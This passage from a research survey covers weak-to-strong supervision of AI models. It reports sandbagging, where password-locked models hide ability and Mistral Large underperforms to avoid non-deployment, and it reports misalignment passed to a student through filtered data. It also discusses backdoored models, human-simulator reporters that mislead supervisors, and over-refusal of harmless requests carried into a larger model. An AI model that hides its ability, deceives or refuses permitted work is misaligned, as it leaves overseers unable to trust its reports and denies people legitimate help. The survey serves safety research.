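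Most of the hidden abilities came from models with about seven billion parameters, and the tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information. Recovery also spread beyond the demonstrated material. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in others, and training on one subject could unlock an ability hidden behind a different password.

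Demonstrations from Llama-7B, an older and less capable model, recovered less of the locked model's ability. The locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its own hidden level, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues attribute the improvement over Llama-7B to weak-to-strong generalisation, since it may have been hard for the locked model to reproduce all of Llama-7B's errors. An auditor who did not know the password could easily mistake this partial recovery for the model's full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as the one Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which tried to elicit dangerous abilities with demonstrations from an earlier version of the model.

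Reinforcement learning can do without good demonstrations if the supervisor can recognise a correct answer. One of the methods they used works as follows.

1. The locked model writes answers to 640 problems.
2. The researchers keep the best 64 answers.
3. They train the model on those answers, then repeat the process with the new model.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining faults, but only if the locked model already produced some good answers without the password. On mathematics, there were rarely good answers to reward, because the model had learnt to imitate Pythia-1B, which is very bad at the task. When the model had learnt to produce random words, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Adding training on mediocre demonstrations often gave high accuracy sooner than reinforcement learning alone.

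A weak supervisor can therefore elicit a hidden ability if it can tell good answers from bad ones and the student sometimes gives a good one. The first condition fails on work that the supervisor can't check. The second might fail if a model hides its ability more thoroughly than these models did. The locked models followed a simple rule that researchers had trained into them, and they did not try to resist further training. In a toy experiment, models that had hidden an ability from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learnt to hide it later, though both kinds eventually recovered it.

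Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, try to detect sandbagging without demonstrations. They add random noise to a model's parameters and see whether its score improves. Noise should not substantially help a model that is already performing as well as it can, but it may disrupt whatever makes a model underperform before it damages the underlying ability. For a password-locked model on school mathematics problems, the best score with noise was on average five times the score without it, though the margin of error was large. When the prompt contained the password, noise did not improve the score.

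In a more natural test, Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, was instructed to do its best on mathematics problems but then came across a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It underperformed, and adding noise raised its score by a factor of about 1.5. When the note instead threatened consequences for doing badly, the factor was 1.08. Each figure comes from a single measurement. The method also needs an answer key to score the model, so a supervisor could use it only on tasks with known answers and would have to hope that the model behaved the same way on other tasks.

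Sandbagging is a particular problem for the more successful weak-to-strong methods, because many of them rely on the student's own judgement. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues reinforces the student's answers, and the EM Posterior method found by Anthropic's agents uses the student's first preferences to correct the teacher's labels. If the student hides what it knows, both methods would treat its false answers as evidence and could reinforce them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lets the strong model identify when it needs the weak labels, and its limitations section warns that weak-to-strong deception could make that judgement unreliable.

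### Traits that pass through harmless data

A teacher can also cause the problem, most obviously by giving bad labels that the student learns from. But a student may pick up a trait even from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment in four steps.

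1. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than it did before.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Much of the evidence comes from students trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The size of the add-on, called its rank, limits how complicated a change it can make. In one experiment with a Qwen model, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% with an add-on of rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the parameters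 of their models, the effect disappeared.

It also depended on the system prompt. The 50.4% came from a test that used the same system prompt as the training, which told the model that it was Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. Without that prompt, the figure was 12.9%. Some of the original results used OpenAI models whose fine-tuning procedure is not public, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation covers those models.

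Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied a more serious trait than a love of wolves, using more ordinary training data than number sequences. They trained a model on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used it as the teacher. The student was a copy of that model from before this training, so it started out aligned. It then learnt from the teacher on harmless prompts in one of three ways.

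- **Imitation.** The student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers.
- **Off-policy distillation.** The student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word in those answers.
- **On-policy distillation.** The student writes its own answers, and the teacher provides only the probability it would have given to each word the student chose.

For imitation and off-policy distillation, another model first removed any misaligned answers from the data. The table below gives the share of coherent but misaligned answers from Llama-3.1-8B students, averaged over four teachers. The original model gave such answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

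| Training method | Varied harmless prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The on-policy result is striking because the student never trained on anything the teacher had written. Filtering out 15% to 20% of the student's own answers during on-policy training did not reduce its misalignment either.

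Askin and colleagues also tested teachers that supervised students on text written by a different model. With Qwen3-14B, they had a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring supervise a student on answers written by a model misaligned on sports summaries. The student then gave misaligned answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring questions, compared with only 5.0% when the two models swapped roles. The text affected how much misalignment passed to the student, but the teacher's probabilities largely determined where it appeared. Checking the training text is therefore a poor safeguard if the teacher is misaligned.

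These results make subliminal learning look less fragile, but they do not refute the claim that it is an artefact of LoRA, because Askin and colleagues also used LoRA. Nief and colleagues could not transmit animal preferences to Llama 3.1 through number sequences, whereas Askin and colleagues transmitted misalignment to a Llama 3.1 model through ordinary answers. Full answers to varied questions probably carry much more of the teacher's general manner than number sequences do.

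Subliminal learning is generally thought to require that teacher and student start as the same model, and the student in Askin and colleagues' main experiments was a copy of the model that became its teacher. A weak teacher and a strong student usually differ in size, so they cannot share a starting point. Subliminal learning is therefore less of a concern in weak-to-strong training, although the student can still learn from labels that are openly bad. It may be more of a concern when a model relabels its own training data for a fresh copy of itself, as in some of the methods that EleutherAI and Anthropic's agents tried, because the teacher and student then share a starting point.

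### Teachers that restore alignment

Askin and colleagues also reversed the roles, using an aligned teacher to train students that they had misaligned with narrow training. The prompts were again not specifically about safety. All three training methods reduced the students' misalignment to near the original model's level. Misaligned teachers, by contrast, had passed on only part of their misalignment to aligned students.

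Askin and colleagues suggest that this result arose because the models had undergone extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them. A student with an aligned teacher was therefore returning to an earlier state, while a student with a misaligned teacher had to move away from it. The result would be much more encouraging if it meant that good behaviour passes from teacher to student more easily than bad behaviour.

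The two tests also differed in difficulty. With imitation and off-policy distillation, a filter removed the misaligned teacher's worst answers, but the student received the aligned teacher's answers unfiltered. The filter cannot be the whole explanation, because on-policy distillation from a misaligned teacher used no filter in the main comparison and still transferred only part of the misalignment.

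The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the teacher was as large as the student, so this was not a weak-to-strong experiment. It shows that narrow misalignment can be shallow enough for an aligned teacher to reverse, but it leaves open whether a much weaker teacher could do the same, or whether any teacher could correct a model that had never been aligned.

*When Agents Collude* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to have a weaker teacher, already trained for honesty, supervise the actions of a stronger student. The student works as an agent under pressure to deceive, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside other agents. The evaluation tests whether the student takes a misaligned action, whether it then reports deceptively, and whether it keeps to its story under further questioning. These measures are closer to what a developer would want to know than a score for labelling replies.

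On-policy distillation also means the weak teacher doesn't have to demonstrate a task that may be beyond it. The student produces the work, and the teacher only has to make honest steps more likely and dishonest ones less likely. But the teacher must still recognise a dishonest step in work more sophisticated than its own, which could be difficult if the deception is subtle.

### Removing a planted behaviour

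There is better evidence that a small model can help remove a specific fault from a larger one. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) deals with removing backdoors. A model trained with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger, then gives the answer the attacker chose. Someone who downloads such a model may not know the backdoor is there, and the fine-tuning methods that most users can afford often leave it in place.

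The defence uses a small model from a trusted source, usually BERT, a language model from 2018. Zhao and colleagues first train it on clean examples of the task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. It then helps to train the larger, compromised model with a loss that has three parts:

$$
L=\alpha L_{\text{labels}}+\beta L_{\text{answers}}+\gamma L_{\text{features}}
$$

$L_{\text{labels}}$ trains the large model to give the correct label, which preserves its accuracy. $L_{\text{answers}}$ trains it to match the small model's predicted probabilities more closely. $L_{\text{features}}$ does the same for its internal representation of each text, after an extra layer converts the small model's representation to the same number of dimensions. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly each term affects training.

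In one test on film reviews, a backdoor in a Llama 3 model worked 99.8% of the time after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on clean data, and 2.2% of the time after the defence. Accuracy on normal reviews fell only from 96.1% to 95.8%. The defence remained effective as the large model grew, with the backdoor working less than 7% of the time in every Qwen2.5 model tested, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On a summarisation task, the backdoor's success rate fell from 95.6% to 0.2%. The defence was less effective against a different backdoor on a news-sorting task, where the success rate in one model fell from 95.2% to 46.8%.

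Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the loss to see which ones mattered. The figures below are averages over three large models with the same kind of backdoor.

| Training of the large model | How often the backdoor still worked |
|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 91% |
| Correct labels and the small model's answers | 81% |
| Correct labels and the small model's features | 15% |
| All three | 10% |

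Training the large model on the small model's answers, as in an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment, made little difference by itself. Most of the improvement came from matching the small model's internal features. The answers probably helped little because the clean training examples never contain the trigger, so the large model can't learn from them how to respond to it. Forcing the large model to represent texts as the small one does may leave less room for a separate representation of the trigger.

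Another difference from the standard experiment is that the large model also trains on correct labels. The small model therefore serves as a reference for how a model without the backdoor represents the text, and does not have to teach the task or draw out the large model's knowledge of it. For this role, being clean matters more than being capable. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a compromised small teacher strengthened a backdoor in a larger model.

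A backdoor in a text classifier is also a much simpler fault than a general disposition to deceive. It has a specific trigger and wrong answer, and the researchers who planted it can check whether it is gone. Human supervisors of a stronger model would usually have neither a fault that well defined nor a way to check that it was gone. They could give the model their judgements, but no internal features to match.

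## What model-on-model experiments show about human supervision

Most weak-to-strong experiments use a small model as the supervisor, but the hope is that people will be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The forum post *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* treats the setup as a model of that problem, although researchers often discuss the setup as a method for solving it. The distinction matters because a method could do very well in these experiments and still fail with human supervisors if the experiments are easier than the real task. Burns and colleagues give two reasons to think the experiments are easier.

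### When copying the supervisor is the easy solution

Burns and colleagues call the first reason imitation saliency. A future model trained on a vast amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If people then train it on their judgements, it may most easily learn to predict those judgements, including the mistakes. The students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models. When the researchers made copying easy by adding the teacher's answer to each question, the students' advantage over their teachers almost vanished.

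*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already described what such a copy might look like. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The video would look fine, but the AI would seem to "know" about the swap, since it had to work out what would happen in order to predict the video.

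The developers therefore train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those cases:

- **The direct translator** takes what the AI has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

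After the swap, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. The training data doesn't favour the translator, because the two gave identical answers there. Mistaken labels make training favour the simulator. If people mislabel 30 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect translator disagrees with 30 labels and a perfect simulator with none.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a training method would fail, and don't estimate how often such situations would arise. They also find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce the translator, since the AI already has the understanding the translator needs.

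The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a proposal for detecting a reporter that answers questions by simulating people. Such a reporter must contain something like a description of how people reason, so a second model that can read its internal state might predict human behaviour more easily. The result could be hard to interpret for language models, because pretraining teaches them a great deal about human beliefs anyway, and finding that knowledge inside a model would not establish that the model uses it to answer questions.

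### Answers already in the pretraining text

The second reason is pretraining leakage, since the students' pretraining data probably already contained answers similar to those their teachers were meant to elicit. A future system might learn things that nobody has written down, for instance through reinforcement learning, and Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit. They also suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompts may work especially well on tasks that are likely to appear in pretraining text.

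The image experiment partly checked this, since the student had never seen a classification label. But a model trained only on pictures has also had no practice in predicting anyone's judgements, so there was little reason to expect it to find imitation easy. The test that added the teacher's answer to the question did make imitation easy, but it used models that had already read plenty of human answers. Neither experiment covers a future system that could be good at predicting human errors while its best knowledge appears in no human text.

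Both gaps probably make the published results too optimistic. But people may have advantages over a small model, since they can look things up, take their time, and decline to label what they don't understand.

### Correct labels, but only for easy cases

Easy-to-hard generalisation builds on that last advantage. The supervisor labels only the cases it can judge reliably, and the experimenters test whether the student also improves on harder ones. The labels are therefore correct but leave out the hard cases, whereas in a weak-to-strong experiment the labels cover every case but include some errors.

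Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on science questions, trivia and school mathematics. They scored models by the supervision gap recovered:

$$
\text{SGR}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{untrained}}{\text{hard}-\text{untrained}}
$$

All three scores come from the same strong model answering hard questions after learning from easy examples, after learning from hard ones, and with no examples. If these scores are 58%, 60% and 50%, the SGR is (58 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 0.8. Unlike PGR, SGR excludes what the strong model could do without supervision.

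The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, even when the supervision consisted of about ten examples in a prompt. It fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On university-level science questions, examples from American eighth grade (age 13 or 14) recovered 74% of the gap, and examples from third grade (age 8 or 9) recovered 57%. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy set gave better results on hard questions than training on the hard set.

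Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has. They acknowledge that the test questions may have been in the pretraining text, and that they could test the model only on questions people had been able to answer. Their results therefore don't rule out a human simulator, a model that predicts what an expert would write. On a university physics question, a human simulator gives the same answer as a model that reports the truth.

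In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator alongside a problem-solving model, on the principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. The evaluator learnt to judge solutions and their individual steps from problems at levels 1 to 3, then scored attempts at problems of every level.

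The most convincing results come from using the evaluator to choose between attempts. A 34-billion-parameter model made 1,024 attempts at each problem, and a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores was right 52.5% of the time across all levels. Without an evaluator, a majority vote over 256 attempts was right 46.0% of the time for a model of the same size trained only on the easy problems, and 46.4% for one trained on all levels. Sun and colleagues found that the evaluator helped more on the harder problems. On programming tasks, using an evaluator trained on introductory problems to pick the best of 16 attempts raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 6.0% to 10.7%.

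Their reinforcement learning result is less impressive than it first appears, because most of the improvement was on easy problems. A seven-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% overall, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on problems of every level. Its accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy problems, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones. The published percentages imply a test with about 262 hard problems, so the model solved roughly 42 of them instead of 39. A different training method, also applied to problems of every level, reduced accuracy on the hard ones to 10.7%.

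A later study found much less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how difficult questions are for models, using the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks. They assumed that a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$
P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}
$$

A model has a 50% probability of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about 88% when its ability is 2 units higher. The researchers estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, sorted each benchmark's questions into ten difficulty levels, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Models mostly improved on levels close to the one they had trained on. On levels further away, the benefit shrank, and models sometimes did worse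 than before training.

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalisation because they used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, which poorly matched what was hard for the models. Questions that people find easy may therefore include many that are hard for models. This is partly good news for supervision, because people can label those questions. But if the work that people cannot check is also harder for the model than anything in its training set, their result suggests that little will transfer. They tested only fine-tuning on reference answers, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that evaluators transfer better.

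Harder work may also look different from easy work. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every training method except plain fine-tuning. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the improvement was close to zero or negative. Supervisors who check only simple, familiar-looking work could be relying on the model to generalise across difficulty and representation at once.

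### The dispute over the analogy

Supporters of the setup can point out that it made a vague problem measurable. Burns and colleagues say earlier research was either largely theoretical or studied people supervising models they could already evaluate. A weak-to-strong experiment works with any pair of models and gives a quick result, so researchers can find a flaw in the design, estimate how much it matters and try to fix it. Burns and colleagues suggest, for example, having third-graders supervise the strongest models and checking whether the results resemble those from experiments where small models are the teachers.

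Jan Leike, who co-wrote that paper and now heads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, similarly says in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the experiments he worked on at OpenAI, including the weak-to-strong ones, shared a flaw in what they measured, and that a cleaner comparison is now possible. He also argues, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), that developers can improve their safeguards gradually as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he expects current strategies to be enough, makes the stronger claim that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure.

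If progress is gradual, the analogy doesn't have to hold all the way from today's models to vastly superhuman ones. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) describes Leike's nearer goal as a model that matches people at alignment research and that people trust to do it more than they trust themselves. That model would then help with the next step. Under this plan, weak supervision has to work only over a modest gap, but people also need some way to tell whether the first such model deserves their trust.

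Sceptics doubt that success on checkable tasks could show that people can supervise systems smarter than themselves. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that such supervision is hard because no one has the correct answers. Weak-to-strong experimenters do have the answers and use them to decide which methods work, as Anthropic did when it used a server to score its agents' attempts. Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, judged in November 2025 that people could still check what current models were doing, and that the misaligned behaviour found so far had been easy to detect. In his view, success with those models is therefore little evidence that people could supervise smarter ones.

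Leike concedes much of this. In January 2026 he said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that basic methods for strengthening human oversight had worked better than he expected. He still expects much to break down once models are far beyond human level. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute goes further, saying good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence about a more capable model that works independently.

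A simple calculation supports the sceptics. Suppose 95% of honest models pass a test on questions with known answers. A model that misleads people only when it expects not to be caught has good reason to answer those questions well, so suppose 95% of such models pass too. Passing then doesn't change the odds that a model is honest. Better tasks or more realistic labels would help only if they made the two kinds of model behave differently.

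But this is an argument for changing the student, which researchers can do. Hubinger himself recommends "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they know what a successful treatment would have to remove. He expects the strongest evidence for a training method may eventually come from testing it on these models. So he accepts stand-ins for future systems, provided some of them are misaligned.

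### An experiment that would separate the two views

A decisive experiment would need human supervisors and a student that can predict them and has a reason to mislead them. Earlier experiments have tested some of these conditions separately.

1. The experimenters choose a subject in which they know the answers but the supervisors, perhaps schoolchildren, share some consistent misconceptions. The student has read plenty of human writing, but it learns this subject from raw data such as measurements, so that it has never read the answers.
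2. They make two versions of the student. One has ordinary training. The other also learns to be truthful where the supervisors can check and to repeat their misconceptions elsewhere.
3. A separate team trains both versions on the supervisors' labels. The team doesn't know which version is which, has no correct answers, and must settle on its method in advance.
4. The experimenters then score both versions, counting separately the questions that the supervisors get wrong.

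Suppose the supervisors are right on 700 of 1,000 questions and share a misconception on the other 300. A perfect human simulator and a perfectly truthful student would both answer the first 700 correctly, but the simulator would get the other 300 wrong while the truthful student would get them right.

If the optimists are right, methods that make the ordinary student truthful on those 300 questions should also work on the misleading one, either now or once researchers improve them. If the sceptics are right, the ordinary student may improve while the misleading one keeps repeating the misconceptions, and the gap between them should grow as students become more capable.

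If further training failed to remove the misleading habit, that would be stronger evidence than if it succeeded, because a habit that researchers planted might be easier to remove than one that a model had developed on its own and acted to preserve.

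## Experiments that carry a small model's alignment over to a larger one

Researchers also use "weak-to-strong" for methods that give a larger model the change that alignment training made in a small model, rather than the small model's labels. These methods need copies of the small model from before and after the training. Each copy assigns a probability to any piece of text, and comparing the two probabilities shows what the training encouraged or discouraged.

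The change that training makes to a small model can be more useful to a larger model than the small model's own answers. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form. The untrained and trained copies of the small model both have little knowledge of tax and tend to reply vaguely, but the trained copy is more likely to request missing details. A larger model that copied the trained one would learn to be vague. If it applied only the change, it would keep its own knowledge of tax and request missing details more often. The change leaves out much of the small model's ignorance because both copies share it.

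Theory also gives a reason to expect a small model's alignment to carry over to a larger one. If fine-tuning reweights a model's probabilities according to a reward, as Li and Liu propose, one can recover that reward by comparing the probabilities before and after training, so the original and fine-tuned models together act as a reward model. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) does not assume that this relationship holds exactly, because that would require training to have brought the small model all the way to the ideal solution.

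This approach could help people supervise a model whose work they can't check, because they could judge a small model's replies instead and transfer the result to the larger one. Any errors in their judgement would transfer too. If reviewers had rewarded flattery, for example, the larger model would also be more inclined to flatter.

### Steering a large model without training it

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration that leaves the large model's parameters fixed. The large model writes several possible continuations of its reply. The method then compares two copies of a small model, one from before alignment training and one from after, and scores each continuation by how much more probable the training made it. The large model continues from the highest-scoring ones, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

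In the first tests, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters guided a search over the outputs of models with up to eight billion. The tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to summarise Reddit posts, and a separate reward model scored the results. On summaries, the search beat the other ways of using the same small models and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the large ones. Most of the large models already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2. On film reviews, a simpler method that adjusts the probability of each next word beat the search when carefully tuned, perhaps because changing a few words is enough to make a review positive.

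A harder test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compared each reply with one of its own, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won, adjusted for reply length. Guidance from small models with seven billion parameters raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score from 34.4% to 37.9%. It also raised the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which the researchers could access only through OpenAI's interface, from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models won only about 10% of their comparisons, so the large models were not simply copying them.

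These are modest gains in preference, as judged by one model. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the large models became more honest or better at refusing harmful requests.

### Training the larger model on the change

In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) measure how alignment training changed the probability of various replies in a small model, then train a larger model until its own probabilities change in a similar way. The larger model can then work without the small one.

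The main test transferred the change from Qwen2 models with 1.5 billion parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. On Arena-Hard, which also measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies, the larger model rose from 39.7% to 49.6%. Training it directly on the same preference data gave a score of 39.3%. Its scores on general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed.

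Zhu and colleagues say the larger model amplifies the small one's alignment, since the small model's win rate had risen only from 2.4% to 4.0%. But percentage points can make an improvement look small when a model almost always loses. The small model's odds of winning a comparison rose by a factor of about 1.7 and the larger model's by about 1.5, so by this measure there was no amplification. The evidence for amplification is stronger in models that had started with less instruction training, where the small model's odds rose about threefold and the larger model's about sevenfold. Some of this may be by design, because the method can push the larger model further than the small one moved, and the researchers found that this gave better results.

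The researchers had less success when they tried to transfer the whole difference between the small base model and its publicly released instruction-following version. The larger base model's score on Arena-Hard rose only from 7.7% to 9.3%. They think the gain was small because a model needs knowledge from high-quality demonstrations, which the transferred difference alone did not supply.

Most of these measures again assess preference. The closest to a measure of honesty is TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The larger model's score on it rose from 41% to 47%, which is evidence of truthfulness rather than honesty. Zhu and colleagues also trained models on Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, but scored them only by how often a judge preferred their replies. Zhu and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they did not consider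 safety or honesty when designing the method.

### Transferring what a small model learnt about mathematics

Work in 2026 has mostly applied the idea to reasoning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small model that reinforcement learning has made better at mathematics. The larger model writes its own solutions, and comparing the small model before and after this training shows which steps the training made more or less likely. The larger model then learns to favour the steps that became more likely.

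The results show that a stronger model can gain more from the change that training made to a small model than from copying the small model itself. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, reinforcement learning had raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 28.5% to 51.3%. A seven-billion-parameter model already scored 56.7%. Training it to match the small model's predictions lowered its score to about 50%, whereas training it on the change raised its score to 63.1%. A four-billion-parameter model from another family, which started even further above the small one, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

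The method can also save computing power. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 chips for the small model and 320 hours for the larger one. Transferring the change to the larger model added only about four hours on eight chips. For the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, the larger model performed better with the transferred change than when trained directly.

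However, the difference between the two small copies is informative only on text that the small model can evaluate. If the larger model drifts into text to which both copies assign very low probability, the difference can be large but meaningless. Feng and colleagues found that a higher score from the small copies did not reliably mean better mathematics, and they had to limit how far the larger model could move from its starting point. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) used only the tenth of positions where the two copies' predictions differed most. This improved accuracy in seven of eight pairings of small and larger models and made no difference in the eighth.

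*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the difference between the predictions of a better and a worse small model and adds it to the larger base model's predictions. This creates an artificial teacher for the larger model to learn from. The teacher stays close to what the larger model already does, so it should not reduce the larger model to the small models' level.

A small model can also influence a larger one through text alone. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to reason in turns with a frozen copy of itself, then replaces the copy with a larger model, which gives the final answer. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a small model with 276 billion parameters raised the score of a model with 975 billion from 78.1% to 81.6%. It also raised the score of Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters from another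 developer, by 11.5 percentage points. Some of Kimi's gain may come from the procedure, which asked for a final answer when reasoning ended, while Kimi working alone had to reach one unprompted. In a test with much smaller Qwen models, the larger model did not clearly improve. It got one fewer mathematics question right out of 128 and two more logic questions.

All of these experiments measure accuracy on tasks with known answers. They are evidence that training can teach a small model reasoning habits that also help a larger one, but they do not test safety behaviours.

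### Image and video generators

The same approach works outside language models, in image generators that gradually turn random noise into a picture. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) describes a way to align a larger generator of this kind without training it. At each step, the method compares a small aligned generator with its unaligned version and adds the difference to the larger generator's update.

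The experiments applied the method to the image generators Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX and the video generator Wan. The larger models improved on scores for human preference, placing the right objects in the right arrangement, and producing legible text. On some scores they overtook the small aligned model. None of these scores measures whether a generator refuses to make harmful images. The method also requires the models to share an internal format for images, which in practice limits it to models from one family.

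### Borrowing a small model's refusals

*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) does measure safety directly, but it transfers a small aligned model's own predictions rather than the change that alignment made in them. The small model helps choose the opening words of a larger model's reply, and the larger model then continues alone. A judge model picks the safest of three versions.

The small model was a Qwen model with three billion parameters. The five larger ones had seven or eight billion and included specialists in medicine, finance and mathematics whose extra training had weakened their refusals. On average, refusals of harmful requests rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on one benchmark, AdvBench, and from 25.9% to 76.4% on another, HarmBench. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, also show the cost:

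| Requests | Refused without help | Refused with help |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 17.5% | 94.4% |
| Harmful (HarmBench) | 15.0% | 79.6% |
| Harmful but disguised (WildJailbreak) | 13.3% | 19.7% |
| Harmless (JBB-Benign) | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| Harmless but easily mistaken for harmful (OR-Bench-Hard) | 11.0% | 22.3% |

The larger model picked up some of the smaller model's over-refusal, and the method did little against disguised requests. The finance model refused those 9.5 percentage points less often with the method than without it. The scores depend on matching standard refusal phrases, so they measure how often a model refuses, not how well it judges harm.

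To measure how much alignment contributed, Chawla and colleagues replaced the small model with its unaligned version. Refusals by the Llama model still rose by about 25 to 52 points, depending on the benchmark, and the aligned version added about 25 more. Alignment training in the small model therefore seems to account for between a third and a half of the gain. Chawla and colleagues credit the rest to the search for a safe reply. The unaligned Qwen model may also have had some tendency to refuse, as a larger Qwen base model in the same study refused about 92% of AdvBench requests without any help.

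### Passing on the training recipe

Researchers can also test training methods on a small model, then apply one that works to a larger model. Only the method carries over, so the larger model still has to be trained with it.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this with the ten faults and Claude Opus 4.8 agents mentioned earlier. The faults included deception, excessive agreement with users, revealing private information and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel on an open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score from a separate evaluator, then repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

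The agents could not train the model on answers from Claude or from any larger model. About three-quarters of their methods used the target model's own outputs. For example, nearly all the methods for reducing excessive agreement trained the model on answers in which it had not given in to the user. This helps explain why a method might work on a model of another size, since a larger model can generate its own, probably better, examples.

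According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. Chen and colleagues then reran the selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For all ten faults, the larger models improved on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also outperformed untreated models in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that has another model invent difficult situations over several turns of conversation. The Petri results are more reliable evidence because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to report.

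The recipes made the smaller models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the faults. The study's check for lost ability used samples too small to detect such drops reliably, so it did not reject these methods. The agents also needed several benchmarks for each fault, since methods developed on only one benchmark did not generalise.

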